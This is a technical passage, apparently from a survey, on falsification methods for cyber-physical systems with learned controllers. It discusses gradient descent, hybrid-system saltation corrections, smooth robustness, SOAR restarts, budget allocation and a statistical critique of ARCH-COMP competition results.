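The sampling methods build signals from control points, whose number the paper doesn't give, whereas descent can change the flow at any moment, so the methods may not have searched the same signals. If only a rapidly changing flow causes a failure, random sampling and annealing may have been unable to find a falsifying input, however long they ran. A fairer test would restrict descent to the same control points by averaging δw over each segment. Without such a test, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the gradient and how much from the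 wider choice of signals.

Descent also increases the time per simulation. The average was about 0.10 seconds without descent, 0.18 seconds for random sampling with descent and 0.21 seconds for annealing with descent. These averages include ordinary samples, so the descent steps themselves must have taken longer. The extra time hardly matters here because the combined methods finished in about a quarter of the allowed time. It would matter more if the other methods had needed only two or three times as many simulations.

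The largest limitation is that all 200 runs used one plant, one network and one requirement. The paper's other example is a small mathematical system with a feed-forward controller. Descent found a violation there without a sampler, but its robustness was only −0.00000077, and the paper doesn't compare descent with other methods on this example.

In one test, *Local Descent* uses the same input format for annealing and descent. The system is a vehicle with two off-centre thrusters, and its motion follows different equations in each of three zones. The search space has 24 dimensions, consisting of two initial coordinates and eleven values per thruster. The search tries to falsify the claim that no run can reach a goal while avoiding two forbidden areas. With 100 simulations per attempt, annealing alone succeeded in 4 of 150 attempts, and annealing with descent succeeded in 16.

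That is a fourfold improvement, but about 89% of attempts still failed. Descent started only from samples with robustness below 2.5, and the published percentages imply that only 41 of the 150 combined attempts reached that level, so descent never ran in the other 109. The test has no learned controller, and its descent calculation uses the vehicle's full equations, so it doesn't show what grey-box access would achieve.

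### When the system switches modes

The vehicle's equations change, which creates a difficulty that the steam condenser doesn't have. Suppose a state rises at 2 units per second until it reaches 1, then at 1 unit per second. Starting from 0, it reaches 1 after 0.5 seconds and 1.5 after one second. Starting from 0.1, it reaches 1 after 0.45 seconds and 1.55 after one second, so the initial difference of 0.1 has shrunk to 0.05.

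Linearising each mode separately misses this. The speed is constant within each mode, so A is zero before and after the switch, and the calculation predicts that the difference will stay at 0.1. *Salted Fisher Information for Hybrid Systems* (2026) explains that nearby runs switch at different times and so spend different amounts of time under each mode's equations.

If the state itself doesn't jump and the switching condition doesn't depend on time, the corrected difference after the switch is

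δx⁺ = δx⁻ + (f⁺ − f⁻)(nᵀδx⁻)/(nᵀf⁻)

The superscripts − and + mark values just before and just after the switch, f is the state's rate of change, and n is the direction perpendicular to the switching boundary. In the example, the formula gives 0.1 + (1 − 2) × 0.1/2 = 0.05.

The saltation matrix makes this correction. *Saltation Matrices* (Kong, Payne and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with balls that fall onto a slope and slide along it without bouncing. The balls start at scattered positions in two dimensions and all end on a line. The impact changes only their velocities, so a calculation that ignores when each ball lands predicts that they will stay scattered above and below the slope.

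The correction fails if a run only grazes the switching boundary, because nᵀf⁻ is then zero and the formula divides by it. A slightly different run might not switch at all. Descent also relies on neighbouring runs going through the same sequence of modes, so in a car it can refine a given sequence of gear shifts, but the global stage has to find new sequences.

When a run never enters the mode in which a violation can occur, Yaghoubi and Fainekos suggest descending towards the boundary of that mode. This could help with the fourth-gear requirement and its infinite robustness values, because the method would first bring the car closer to the shift. But it requires the boundary's location, which linearisations alone don't provide. Switches at fixed times are easier to handle because all runs switch together, so no correction is needed.

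### Kinks in the network

The grey-box method requires smooth activation functions. Many networks instead use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Yaghoubi and Fainekos suggest extending the method to ReLU networks with the techniques for switching systems.

A kink in a ReLU should cause less trouble than most mode switches. The ReLU's output is continuous at zero, so the controller's command and the plant's rate of change are continuous too. In the saltation formula, f⁺ therefore equals f⁻ and the correction disappears. The matrix A still changes abruptly, so if the linearisations are too far apart in time, the estimated time of the change may be wrong.

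Inactive neurons also limit descent. If a neuron's input stays below zero for the whole run, a small change to the signal doesn't affect the neuron's output. The gradient therefore doesn't show how the controller would behave if the neuron became active, even if that is when the controller fails.

### Making robustness differentiable

Descent towards z\* uses only one moment of the run. That is often enough to falsify an "always" requirement, which a single bad moment violates. An "eventually" requirement is harder to falsify, because its condition has to fail at every moment in the window.

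Suppose the speed must eventually drop to 56 or less, and in the current run it dips to 55 at one moment and 55.2 at another, giving margins of 1 and 0.8. To violate the requirement, the search has to raise both dips above 56, but the exact robustness depends only on the deeper one. Descent raises the speed at the deeper dip until the other becomes the lower of the two, then switches to that one and may undo some of its earlier progress.

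Smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum let several moments contribute. A common approximation of the maximum of the margins a₁, …, a_m is

(1/k) log(e^(ka₁) + … + e^(ka_m))

where a larger k gives a more accurate result. With k = 2, the two dips receive 60% and 40% of the gradient, so a step works on both. The approximate robustness is 1.26 instead of 1.

In their 2018 preprint on the grey-box method, Yaghoubi and Fainekos decided against smooth robustness because its accuracy depended on the settings and the available tools were immature. Several tools now support it. *STLCG++* (2025) describes a common practice of starting with a small k and increasing it during the optimisation to make the approximation more exact. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) also replaces the value at a single moment with a weighted sum over an interval.

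Longer simulations produce more samples, and the approximation can spread the gradient across so many of them that the most critical moments have too little influence. Suppose the speed limit is 60, five samples show a speed of 59, and all the others show 58. If the approximation may be wrong by at most 2, the five fastest samples receive 66% of the gradient when there are 10 others, 14% when there are 1,000 and 5% when there are 10,000.

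*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving distant samples no weight. For a minimum, a sample with margin a gets the weight (θ − a)/γ if a is below a threshold θ, and zero otherwise. The constant γ controls the smoothing, and θ is set so that the weights sum to 1. In the example with 1,000 other samples, the same error limit gives γ ≈ 4 and θ ≈ 1.8. The five samples with a margin of 1 share the whole gradient equally, and adding more samples with a margin of 2 doesn't change that.

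Damera and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that briefly enters a forbidden zone and then waits outside it. As the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the weight on the samples inside the zone fell from 0.22 to 0.04 with a version of the logarithmic formula, but stayed at 1 with the new one. When they optimised the arm's motion, the new formula typically produced a satisfactory run after one or two updates, while the logarithmic version took between 4.5 and 19.5 updates. A third formula, based on generalised means, was as fast as the new one.

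These experiments looked for runs that satisfy a requirement, so the speed advantage they showed may not carry over to falsification. The method's main guarantee, that a run with positive approximate robustness satisfies the requirement, is also less important in falsification, because a falsifier can compute the exact robustness after every simulation and use the approximation only to choose a direction. The zero weights also have a drawback, since the search direction does not account for a sample just above the threshold that is about to become critical.

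Smoothing the robustness formula doesn't make the system itself smooth. The gradient also stays zero where the score doesn't depend on the input, as with throttle changes after the time window ends.

### Optimal control on a fitted model

When the simulator provides no usable derivatives, a search can fit a model that does. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* describes a method called FalConN that does most of its descent on such a model:

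1. Simulate an input that jumps at random between the ends of its range, and record the run.
2. Train a neural differential equation, in which a small network computes the state's rate of change. It represents the whole closed loop, including the controller.
3. Use symbolic regression, a search over formulas, to replace the trained network with a short formula.
4. Find an input that minimises a smooth version of robustness on this formula.
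5. Run that input on the real simulator. If it violates the requirement there, stop. Otherwise, add the run to the data and return to step 2.

Step 4 is an optimal control problem. The solver treats the input and state at every time step as unknowns, with equations that force each state to follow from the one before. Because the model is a formula with exact derivatives, the solver can make up to 2,000 major iterations without running a simulation. It can still get stuck, since it is a local optimiser. As with Synthify's proxy, a failure found on the model counts only after the rerun in step 5 confirms it. In one successful case, the predicted robustness was −2.13 and the simulated value was −2.014.

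Lasse Kötz, Jonas Sjöberg and Knut Åkesson tested FalConN on the levitating magnet, with ten attempts per requirement and at most ten simulations per attempt. The table compares their results with competition results for FReaK, which fits a linear model in transformed variables. Each tool could use its own input format.

| Requirement | FalConN successes | FalConN mean simulations | FReaK successes | FReaK mean simulations |
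|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to within 3% tolerance | 10 | 3.0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Return to within 4% tolerance | 10 | 2.4 | 10 | 30.9 |
| Rise and settle in three seconds | 6 | 4.8 | 10 | 192.3 |

FReaK did slightly better on the 3% tolerance, while FalConN needed far fewer simulations on the other two requirements. FalConN failed four times on the last one, but this changes the comparison little, because restarting it after every ten unsuccessful simulations would take about 11 or 12 simulations per violation on average. These counts leave out the time spent training the network, searching for a formula and solving the control problem in every round.

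The results also slightly understate how well FalConN would perform in practice. When the solver stopped without converging, the experimenters didn't count the run as a success, even if its input happened to falsify the real system. An engineer looking for a failure would have no reason to discard that input.

As with the steam condenser, part of the advantage may come from the input signals. On the two tolerance requirements, FalConN could change the magnet's reference position every 0.2 seconds, or about 200 times in a 40-second run, and the violations it found used rapid changes. In the constrained version of the competition, other tools could use only three values. The paper also compares FalConN's results with that version, but we can infer little about the search methods from the difference in simulation counts there.

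Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson chose the magnet because it was the only competition system with several requirements and no mode switching. A smooth differential equation suits such a system, but it would model a car's gear shift as a gradual change, so the solver would optimise an input for a car that shifts differently from the real one. Extending the method to switching systems remains future work.

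## Dividing the simulations between the two stages

A simulation used to refine one candidate can't also be used to look for a better one. A two-stage search therefore needs rules for when to start a local search, when to abandon it and where to start the next one. Some tools fix these rules in advance, and others adjust them based on the results.

### Fixed triggers

The simplest trigger for descent counts the simulations since the search last found a new lowest robustness. A search might begin descent after 50 random samples or 30 annealing steps without improvement. Yaghoubi and Fainekos used this kind of trigger in the steam-condenser experiment, where descent found violations that sampling alone missed.

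With random sampling, such a trigger depends less on the system than it seems to. Suppose the search has drawn n samples. If the draws are independent and no two have the same robustness, each of the first n + 50 samples is equally likely to have the lowest. The probability that the next 50 bring no improvement is therefore n/(n + 50), whatever the robustness function looks like. That is 17% after 10 samples and 80% after 200, so the trigger works much like a randomised limit on the number of samples. In annealing, each input depends on the one before, so 30 steps without improvement can indicate that the search is stuck in a valley, but they can also mean that the temperature is still too high.

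*ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that allowed 300 simulations per attempt, which the Breach toolbox divided on a fixed schedule. Breach first tried up to 64 corners, inputs with each control point at one end of its range. It then brought the total to 100 with quasi-random samples, which cover the space more evenly than random ones. It used the remaining 200 simulations for Nelder-Mead searches from the inputs with the lowest robustness.

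A fixed allotment of simulations can work for one input format and fail for another. Three throttle values and two brake values give only 32 corners, and Breach found a violation of the 120 speed limit in all 50 attempts, after 11 simulations on average. In the other format, throttle and brake could each change every 5 seconds during a 50-second run, which gives about a million corners. Breach tried at most 64 of them and found no violation in 50 attempts.

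### Queues and stopping rules

Breach searches from the best seeds first, whereas Mosaic and FalsifAI use a first-in-first-out queue. Best-first order can waste simulations if the ten best seeds all lie in the same valley, because all ten local searches may end at the same minimum. A queue takes every seed in turn but may reach new ones too late. At 50 simulations per seed, 30 waiting seeds use up a budget of 1,500, so the search never reaches a promising seed added behind them.

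The rule for abandoning a local search can be simple. One tool in the 2020 competition, zlscheck, follows the gradient of robustness and restarts when it generates the same input twice in a row. This ends a search where the gradient is zero, or at a corner of the input range where every step would go out of bounds. But the rule misses a search that is slowly approaching a local minimum with positive robustness. The step size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 steps it is still a tenth of its original value, and the input can keep changing slightly until the budget runs out.

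Line-search falsification, which Ramezani and colleagues use for comparison, has no trigger for switching between stages. It draws random lines through the input space and optimises along segments of them, so it explores and refines at the same time.

### How SOAR chooses its restarts

SOAR (stochastic optimization with adaptive restart) uses Gaussian processes to decide where a local search should start and how far it should reach. Mathesen, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Falsification of cyber-physical systems with robustness uncertainty quantification through stochastic optimization*, applied it to falsification and reported that it found violations faster than existing methods. Khandait (2022), in *Inside the Box*, sets out a Python version, which works roughly as follows:

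1. Simulate 20 inputs from the whole space and fit a global Gaussian process to their robustness.
2. Use the global model to choose a restart point, simulate it, and centre a trust region on it.
3. If this box contains fewer than 15 simulated inputs, add random ones.
4. Fit a local Gaussian process to the inputs in the box, and simulate the input with the highest expected improvement.
5. Move or resize the box and return to step 4, for at most 15 rounds.
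6. When the local search ends, return to step 2 with the new results.

A full local search takes about 30 simulations, and up to half of them only supply data for the local model. A total of 300 simulations allows about nine full local searches.

For the restart point, SOAR modifies expected improvement, because the ordinary score tends to favour inputs close to good ones that the search already knows. SOAR keeps only the candidates whose expected improvement is at least a fraction α of the highest. Among these, it picks the one with the largest crowding distance:

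Σₗ minⱼ |xₗ − xⱼ,ₗ|

Here xₗ is the candidate's value at control point l, and xⱼ,ₗ is the value of simulated input j at the same control point. Suppose α is 0.8 and three candidates have expected improvements of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.10, with crowding distances of 2, 25 and 60. The threshold is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24, which rules out the third candidate, and SOAR picks the second because it is less crowded than the first. If the expected improvement is zero everywhere, every candidate passes and SOAR picks the least crowded one, so it keeps spreading out its samples on a plateau.

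Because each control point is considered separately in the formula, a combination that has never been simulated can have a crowding distance of zero. For example, after simulations at (50, 0) and (0, 50), the candidate (50, 50) has a crowding distance of zero, although it is 50 units from both. As the simulated values fill each range, the distance becomes a poor indicator of which combinations are untried.

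### How the trust region moves

Inside the box, SOAR checks how well the local model predicted the last result. It computes the ratio

ρ = (actual fall in robustness)/(predicted fall in robustness)

where both falls run from the centre of the box to the new input. Khandait's experiments use thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, and apparently factors of 0.75 for shrinking the box and 1.25 for expanding it. The next table shows what happens if the centre has a robustness of 10 and the model predicts 6 for the new input.

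| Simulated robustness | ρ | Centre of the box | Size of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 0.125 | stays | shrinks to 75% |
| 8 | 0.5 | moves to the new input | stays the same |
| 5 | 1.25 | moves to the new input | grows to 125% |

(The thesis prints the condition for growth as ρ < 0.75, which must be a misprint for ρ > 0.75.) The area in which the model is used therefore grows after a good prediction and shrinks after a bad one, because the model may be more accurate in a smaller area.

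According to Corso and colleagues, SOAR selects a new region when the current one no longer brings improvement. The Python version makes this decision partly at random. It divides the size of the trust region by the distance between the two furthest points in the subregion, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and ends the local search if the number exceeds the ratio. At a ratio of 0.4, a uniform draw ends the search with probability 60%. If the ratio starts at 1 and SOAR makes this check after each reduction, three failures in a row end the search with probability 82%. A local search that keeps improving can therefore use all its rounds, while one that keeps failing usually ends early and frees its remaining simulations.

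### How well SOAR worked

In the 2020 competition, the toolbox S-TaLiRo used SOAR on almost all the benchmarks. The table compares SOAR with Breach's fixed schedule on some requirements for which both tools had to use the same input format. Each tool had 50 attempts, and the averages cover only successful attempts.

| Requirement | SOAR successes | SOAR mean simulations | Breach successes | Breach mean simulations |
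|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, 3% tolerance | 49 | 68.0 | 50 | 6.0 |
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 50 | 170.3 | 0 | – |
| Engine below 3,000 implies speed below 50 | 39 | 207.2 | 0 | – |
| Chain of cars, nested requirement on gaps | 50 | 74.9 | 16 | 84.7 |
| Steam condenser | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Breach needed only six simulations on the magnet, so it must have found the violation while testing its opening corners, before any local search began. SOAR was more useful where the opening samples revealed no violation. But the tools also use different local searches, so we can't tell from the table how much of SOAR's advantage came from its restarts. SOAR didn't beat Breach on either of the two systems with learned controllers, the magnet and the condenser.

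Khandait's own test shows how a restart rule can fail when robustness guides the search away from the failures. The search chooses a starting point in a square where both coordinates range from −1 to 1. Runs from the lower part of the square pass close to an unsafe area but never enter it. The failures come from runs that start in a box near one corner, where different equations apply. That box covers only 0.25% of the square.

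With 300 simulations per attempt, PySOAR, the Python version of SOAR, succeeded in 11 of 50 attempts, and uniform random sampling succeeded in 17. The difference could be chance, but SOAR showed no benefit from its models. A variant, PySOAR-C, succeeded in 39. Its global stage still uses robustness, but its local stage looks for inputs that bring the run closer to a mode the search hasn't visited. Using PySOAR-C requires knowing where the modes begin, and the test covered only one two-dimensional system.

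### Joining short runs into a failure

SOAR simulates every candidate from beginning to end. Kuřátko and Ratschan (2014), in *Combined Global and Local Search for the Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, instead build a failing run from short segments. Their systems switch between modes but have no external input, so they search for an initial state from which the system reaches an unsafe state, however long that takes.

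The global stage picks random states and simulates briefly forward and backward from each. A path is a chain of these simulated segments that leads from the initial states to the unsafe ones, possibly with jumps between segments. Its total gap is the distance from the initial set to the first segment, plus the length of every jump, plus the distance from the last segment to the unsafe set. For example, a path that starts 0.1 outside the initial set, jumps 0.3 between its two segments and ends 0.2 short of the unsafe set has a total gap of 0.6. A jump between modes counts as infinitely long, so a path with a finite total gap can change modes only within a simulated segment.

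A shortest-path algorithm selects a sequence of simulated segments, and the local stage tries to close the gaps between them by changing their starting states and durations. It uses the derivatives of each segment's end state with respect to both. If the local search gets stuck before closing the gaps, or the simulation breaks down, the global stage adds more segments and the next local search starts from whichever path is then shortest. Adding new states without simulating from them wouldn't help, because a detour through an extra point is never shorter than a direct jump.

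Kuřátko and Ratschan ran this segment-joining method 100 times on a navigation problem with 16 modes and found a failing path in 99 runs. A comparison method also combined random starts with derivative-based search, but simulated each start for a fixed time. It succeeded in 85 runs with a limit of 10 time units and in 89 with a limit of 20. In successful runs, the segment-joining method simulated 1,937 time units on average, more than the comparison method did with the limit of 10 (1,260) but less than it did with the limit of 20 (2,935).

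The method needs a simulator that can start in any state and run backward, which many industrial models can't do. With a recurrent controller, the simulator would also have to set the network's memory. The search accepts a path even if very small jumps remain, so an engineer should confirm the failure with one continuous simulation from the initial state.

### What convergence promises within 1,500 simulations

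Kuřátko and Ratschan prove that a version of their algorithm finds a failing run with probability 1. The proof assumes that the state space is closed and bounded, that a failing run exists and ends inside the unsafe set instead of on its edge, and that runs starting near it stay near it. It also assumes that the random starting states can fall anywhere in the space and that the simulations are exact. The strongest assumption is that the local search succeeds from every path whose cost is below some positive number ε.

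The failing run can be divided into segments of fixed duration. With unlimited random sampling, a simulation will eventually start close enough to the beginning of each segment. Together these simulations form a path with a cost of at most ε. The lowest-cost path therefore also has a cost of at most ε, so by assumption the local search succeeds when it starts from that path.

Random sampling can take a very long time to find a start that is close enough. Suppose a start qualifies if each state variable lies within a certain tenth of its range. With four variables, one random start in 10,000 qualifies, so 1,500 starts have a 14% chance of including at least one. With ten variables, the chance is 0.000015%. The proof requires such a start for every segment, and nobody knows ε in advance.

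Uniform random sampling has the same guarantee whenever the falsifying inputs fill some volume, yet in the earlier example it would succeed in only about 1.5% of attempts. The guarantee therefore doesn't help in choosing between methods. It is a reason to keep sampling the whole space, because a search that stops doing so may never find a failure it missed at the start.

### How much each stage should get

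The example with the filtered seeds gives a rough way to divide a budget. Suppose the filter passes a share s of all random samples and each local search takes L simulations. If every seed that passes gets a local search, g global samples lead to gsL local simulations. A budget of B therefore pays for

g = B/(1 + sL)

The next table uses the earlier values: 1% of inputs lie in the basin, the filter passes 80% of these, and L is 50. The budget is 1,500 simulations.

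| Share of bad seeds that pass | Global samples | Local searches | Chance of finding a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 133 | 27 | 65.6% |
| 5% | 387 | 22 | 95.5% |
| 1% | 792 | 14 | 99.8% |

The more selective the filter, the more simulations should go to the global stage. The size of the basin has little effect on the division. If the basin were ten times smaller and the filter passed 5% of bad seeds, the number of global samples would rise only from 387 to 424, although the chance of success would fall to 29%.

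### An illustrative schedule

An illustrative, untested schedule for 1,500 simulations uses 200 for an opening sample, 1,000 for local searches and 300 for new global samples.

1. Simulate 40 corners and 160 uniformly random inputs, and rank them by robustness.
2. Start a local search from the lowest-ranked seed that isn't close to the start or end of an earlier local search. For every fourth local search, ignore robustness and take the seed farthest from all earlier ones.
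3. End the local search after 15 simulations without a new low, or after 50 in total.
4. If it was still improving at the cap, put its best input in a queue for another turn, provided that its recent progress would bring it below zero within 50 more simulations.
5. After every 50 local simulations, draw 15 fresh random inputs and add them to the seeds.

The whole search ends at the first violation. Under the middle row's assumptions, the 500 global samples would contain about 29 seeds worth trying. The 1,000 local simulations would allow about 35 per seed, so some local searches must stop early if every seed is to be tried. The fourth rule distinguishes between runs that have similar robustness at the cap. If robustness fell from 6 to 3 over the last 25 simulations, it would reach zero in another 25 at that rate. A run that fell from 3.2 to 3 would need another 375, and those simulations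 are better used elsewhere.

The limit of 15 simulations without a new low suits a local search that uses only a few simulations per step. A search that estimates the slope by nudging each of forty control points needs 41 simulations before it can move, so the limit would end it before its first step. Such a search needs a longer limit or a way to estimate the slope with fewer simulations.

Choosing every fourth seed without regard to robustness protects against cases like Khandait's, where the inputs with the best robustness scores are far from the failures. It wastes up to a quarter of the local simulations when robustness does predict where the failures are.

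### Signs of a bad split in the log

An engineer can judge a division only if the log records where each local search started and ended, its lowest robustness, how many simulations it used and why it stopped. Three patterns suggest that the simulations are going to the wrong place:

- **Repeated arrival at the same minimum.** If 12 of 15 local searches end near the same input with a robustness of 0.8, the seeds are too similar. The next simulations should go to fresh global samples, and the search should reject seeds close to that input. If the robustness is the same but the inputs are far apart, the cause is more likely a plateau, and a different score may help more than different seeds.
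- **Local searches that reach their cap while still improving.** Here the search is trying too many seeds for too short a time. Fewer, longer local searches would help, as would a method that needs fewer simulations per step. If the improvements keep shrinking, however, the search may be settling on a floor above zero, and a longer cap would only confirm it.
- **Seeds that never improve.** The local step may be so large that it jumps over the valley, or so small that robustness doesn't change measurably. A few simulations with different step sizes from the same seed can test this. If no step size helps, the seeds probably lie on flat ground or already at local minima, and the local stage should give up its simulations to the global stage.

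## How two-stage search compares with random sampling and single optimisers

Dividing the budget well is only worth the effort if two-stage search beats simpler methods. Published comparisons don't settle whether it does, partly because competing tools often search different signals, have different budgets or don't count all their simulations. These differences can affect the results more than the choice of search method.

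### What a fair comparison requires

Tools being compared should search the same input signals. The yearly competition has two versions. In the first, each team chooses its own signals within broad limits, and in the second, every team uses the same fixed signal format. For the levitating magnet with a neural-network controller, Khandait and colleagues report that random sampling took 38.6 simulations on average to find a violation of the standard requirement in the first version and 277.2 in the second. A tool tested in the first version could therefore look seven times as fast as one tested in the second without searching any better.

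The budgets should match too. Most tools in the 2026 competition could use 1,500 simulations per attempt, but CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, stopped after 100. ConBO-LS, a Bayesian optimiser, had 1,500 to share among all of a system's requirements. The automatic transmission has ten requirements, so another tool could use up to 15,000 simulations on it, ten times as many as ConBO-LS. ConBO-LS makes up for some of this by searching for violations of several requirements at once.

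Comparisons should count the effort spent on any preparation, including simulations, such as Mosaic's 20,000 training runs, and human work. ATheNA, a tool that uses simulated annealing, used an extra scoring function for each requirement, written manually after reverse-engineering the model. For the requirement to stay in first gear, this function favours signals whose first three throttle values are close to 35%, 0% and 50%. It has all the weight in the score, so the search ignores robustness and relies on an engineer having already done much of the work of finding those values. Even so, ATheNA succeeded in only five of ten attempts with free signals.

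Failed attempts cost simulations as well, but the competition's averages are meant to cover only successful ones. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s, successful attempts take m simulations on average, and failed ones use up the whole budget B. An engineer who keeps starting new attempts until one succeeds can expect to use

m + B(1 − s)/s

simulations. On the magnet's standard requirement with free signals, ARIsTEO, which searches a fitted model and checks the results on the real one, averaged 25.0 simulations. This looks better than random sampling's 38.6. However, ARIsTEO succeeded in only three of ten attempts, so the formula gives 3,525 simulations per violation.

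That figure is slightly unfair to ARIsTEO. The published mean and median imply that all three successes came within 50 simulations, so an engineer could have restarted it after 50 instead of 1,500. The expected number of simulations would then be about 142, still more than three times the figure for random sampling.

Averages in the same row of the competition's tables may not be comparable, because one ConBO-LS entry seems to include failed attempts, while random sampling's entries appear to leave them out. In that entry, ConBO-LS falsified a nested requirement on the chain of cars in one attempt out of ten, with a mean of 1,387.3 simulations and a median of 1,500. The mean and median would be equal if they covered only the one successful attempt. Nine failures at 1,500 simulations each and one success at 373 would produce both figures.

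### How much ten or thirty trials can show

A tool that succeeds in all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as low as about 74% (one-sided 95% confidence bound), since at that rate the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.74^10, or about 5%. By the same calculation, a tool that fails all ten could have a true rate as high as about 26%.

With 30 trials, these limits become about 90% and 10%, but moderate differences are still hard to detect. On the distance requirement with the TD3 cruise controller, Mosaic succeeded in 22 of 30 trials (73%) and Breach in 18 (60%). The difference is 13 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12. If both methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Mosaic would have needed about 26 successes to make chance an unlikely explanation. If 73% and 60% were the true rates, detecting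 the difference with 80% probability would take about 190 trials per method.

Average simulation counts are noisy too. When failures are rare, the number of random simulations until the first one has a standard deviation about as large as its mean. A mean based on ten attempts has a standard error of roughly a third of its value, so a tool that averages 40 simulations and one that averages 70 may be equally fast.

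### The 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in the falsification category in 2026. Each team ran its own tool ten times per requirement and submitted the inputs it found. Tanmay Khandait then used a reference checker to test whether these inputs stayed within the allowed ranges and violated the requirements. Khandait is also on the team that entered ConBO-LS and Part-X, but the checker and its results are public.

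This check catches false successes, but it can't detect whether a team miscounted its simulations or exceeded the limit. The *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same limit of 1,500 simulations, but successful attempts by the model-fitting tool FReaK averaged 1,723.6 on one requirement for the chain of cars, and FlexiFal's averaged 7,000 on a synthetic system.

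Most of the competition's requirements are also easy to violate at random. In the 2026 table for fixed signals, excluding the synthetic systems, random sampling succeeded in all ten attempts on 15 of the 22 requirements for which it has results. No tool can have a higher observed success rate on those 15, though it can use fewer simulations. The other seven are more useful for comparing tools. For example, random sampling never exceeded the 120 speed limit, while ForeSee did in eight of ten attempts and CRLFal in all ten.

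Few of the tools are two-stage searches in the sense used here. Mosaic, FalsifAI and the grey-box method of Yaghoubi and Fainekos didn't take part. ForeSee has two layers, but the upper one doesn't choose regions of the input space.

### The magnet and the steam condenser

The requirement that the magnet return to within tolerance has two versions, with a tolerance of 0.005 plus either 3% or 4% of the reference value. The 4% version is harder to violate because it allows larger errors.

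The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. FReaK's results come from 2025, since it didn't compete in 2026. GLLMPro uses a language model to propose inputs.

| Tool | 3%, free signals | 3%, fixed signals | 4%, free signals | 4%, fixed signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 (38.6) | 10 (277.2) | no result | no result |
| ForeSee | 10 (72.9) | 10 (126.6) | 9 (326.1) | 5 (808.8) |
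| Part-X | 10 (15.2) | 10 (145.8) | no result | no result |
| ConBO-LS | 10 (366.9) | 10 (75.9) | 0 | 0 |
| ATheNA | 10 (198.3) | 10 (52.9) | 0 | 1 (305.0) |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25.0) | 10 (129.2) | 0 | 4 (357.8) |
| GLLMPro | no result | 10 (158.2) | no result | 10 (170.1) |
| FReaK, 2025 | 10 (2.0) | 10 (37.2) | 10 (30.9) | 10 (534.0) |

On the 3% version, random sampling needed about half as many simulations as ForeSee with free signals and about twice as many with fixed signals. Neither difference is much larger than chance could produce with ten attempts each. With free signals, the medians were close, at 27 simulations for random sampling and 32 for ForeSee.

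The results for ConBO-LS are harder to explain. It tests 100 initial samples from the input space before using its model to select more. With fixed signals, its median was 83 simulations, so at least half of its attempts succeeded during this initial sampling. Its lead over random sampling with fixed signals therefore can't be mainly due to Bayesian optimisation. The lead may be due to chance, or ConBO-LS may have drawn its initial samples more evenly.

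With free signals, ConBO-LS needed a median of 236 simulations, so at least half of its attempts found no violation in the first 100. Random sampling, with a mean of 38.6, should find one within 100 simulations about 93% of the time. If ConBO-LS draws its opening samples at random from the same signals, the chance of five or more such failures in ten attempts is below 0.1%. The two methods almost certainly searched different signals, so we can learn little about them by comparing 366.9 with 38.6.

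The 4% version would be a better test of whether guidance helps, but the competition has no result for random sampling on it. In 2025, Khandait and colleagues said that nobody had tested random sampling with free signals on this requirement, on the steam condenser or on two others. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues nevertheless list zero successes for random sampling on all four, apparently because they read the missing results as failures. ForeSee's 9 out of 10 is better than the zeros for ConBO-LS, ATheNA and ARIsTEO, but it is not evidence that ForeSee beats random sampling.

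ForeSee's results also vary. On the 4% version, it had eight successful attempts in 2025. In 2026, it had nine with free signals and five with fixed signals. The difference between eight and five could easily be due to chance.

The magnet's third requirement restricts the reference to values between 1.95 and 2.05 and combines three conditions on how the magnet responds in the first few seconds. With fixed signals in 2025, random sampling found a violation in eight of ten attempts, while ForeSee found none. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so ForeSee's guidance made the search worse on at least this requirement, even though its ability to target one condition at a time should have helped.

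The competition has no result for random sampling on the steam condenser either. In 2026, no tool that tried the condenser found a violation. In 2025, FReaK falsified it in all ten attempts with free signals, using 45.1 simulations on average. The other five tools with results all failed.

FReaK fits a model to its simulations, computes which states the model can reach, and solves an optimisation problem to find the run with the lowest robustness. It then simulates that run's input on the real system and adds the result to its data. Yaghoubi and Fainekos's grey-box search also succeeded on a steam condenser. Both methods use information about how the system responds to its input over time, whereas most of the unsuccessful tools rely mainly on robustness values. This is the best evidence in the competition that a more informed search can find failures that ordinary optimisers miss. But FReaK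 could choose its own signals, and it has no result with the fixed signals. It isn't clear whether the fixed format allows any violation.

### Four optimisers on learned controllers

Song and colleagues ran four optimisers on 23 controllers trained by reinforcement learning and on conventional controllers. They used Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES from the Breach toolbox, and simulated annealing and SOAR from S-TaLiRo. Each optimiser had 30 trials per controller and 300 simulations per trial. They searched for violations of each system's main safety requirement, such as keeping a safe distance.

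None of the four methods falsified any of 12 learned controllers, including all those for the steam condenser, chemical reactor, wind turbine and water tank. In every trial, the first simulation falsified three others, which park a car or land a rocket. The methods could therefore differ only on the remaining eight. The next table shows the number of successful trials on these eight and on the conventional fuel controller. PPO and A2C are two more reinforcement-learning algorithms.

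| Controller | Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping, PPO | 30 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Lane keeping, A2C | 30 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Lane keeping, SAC | 30 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
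| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |

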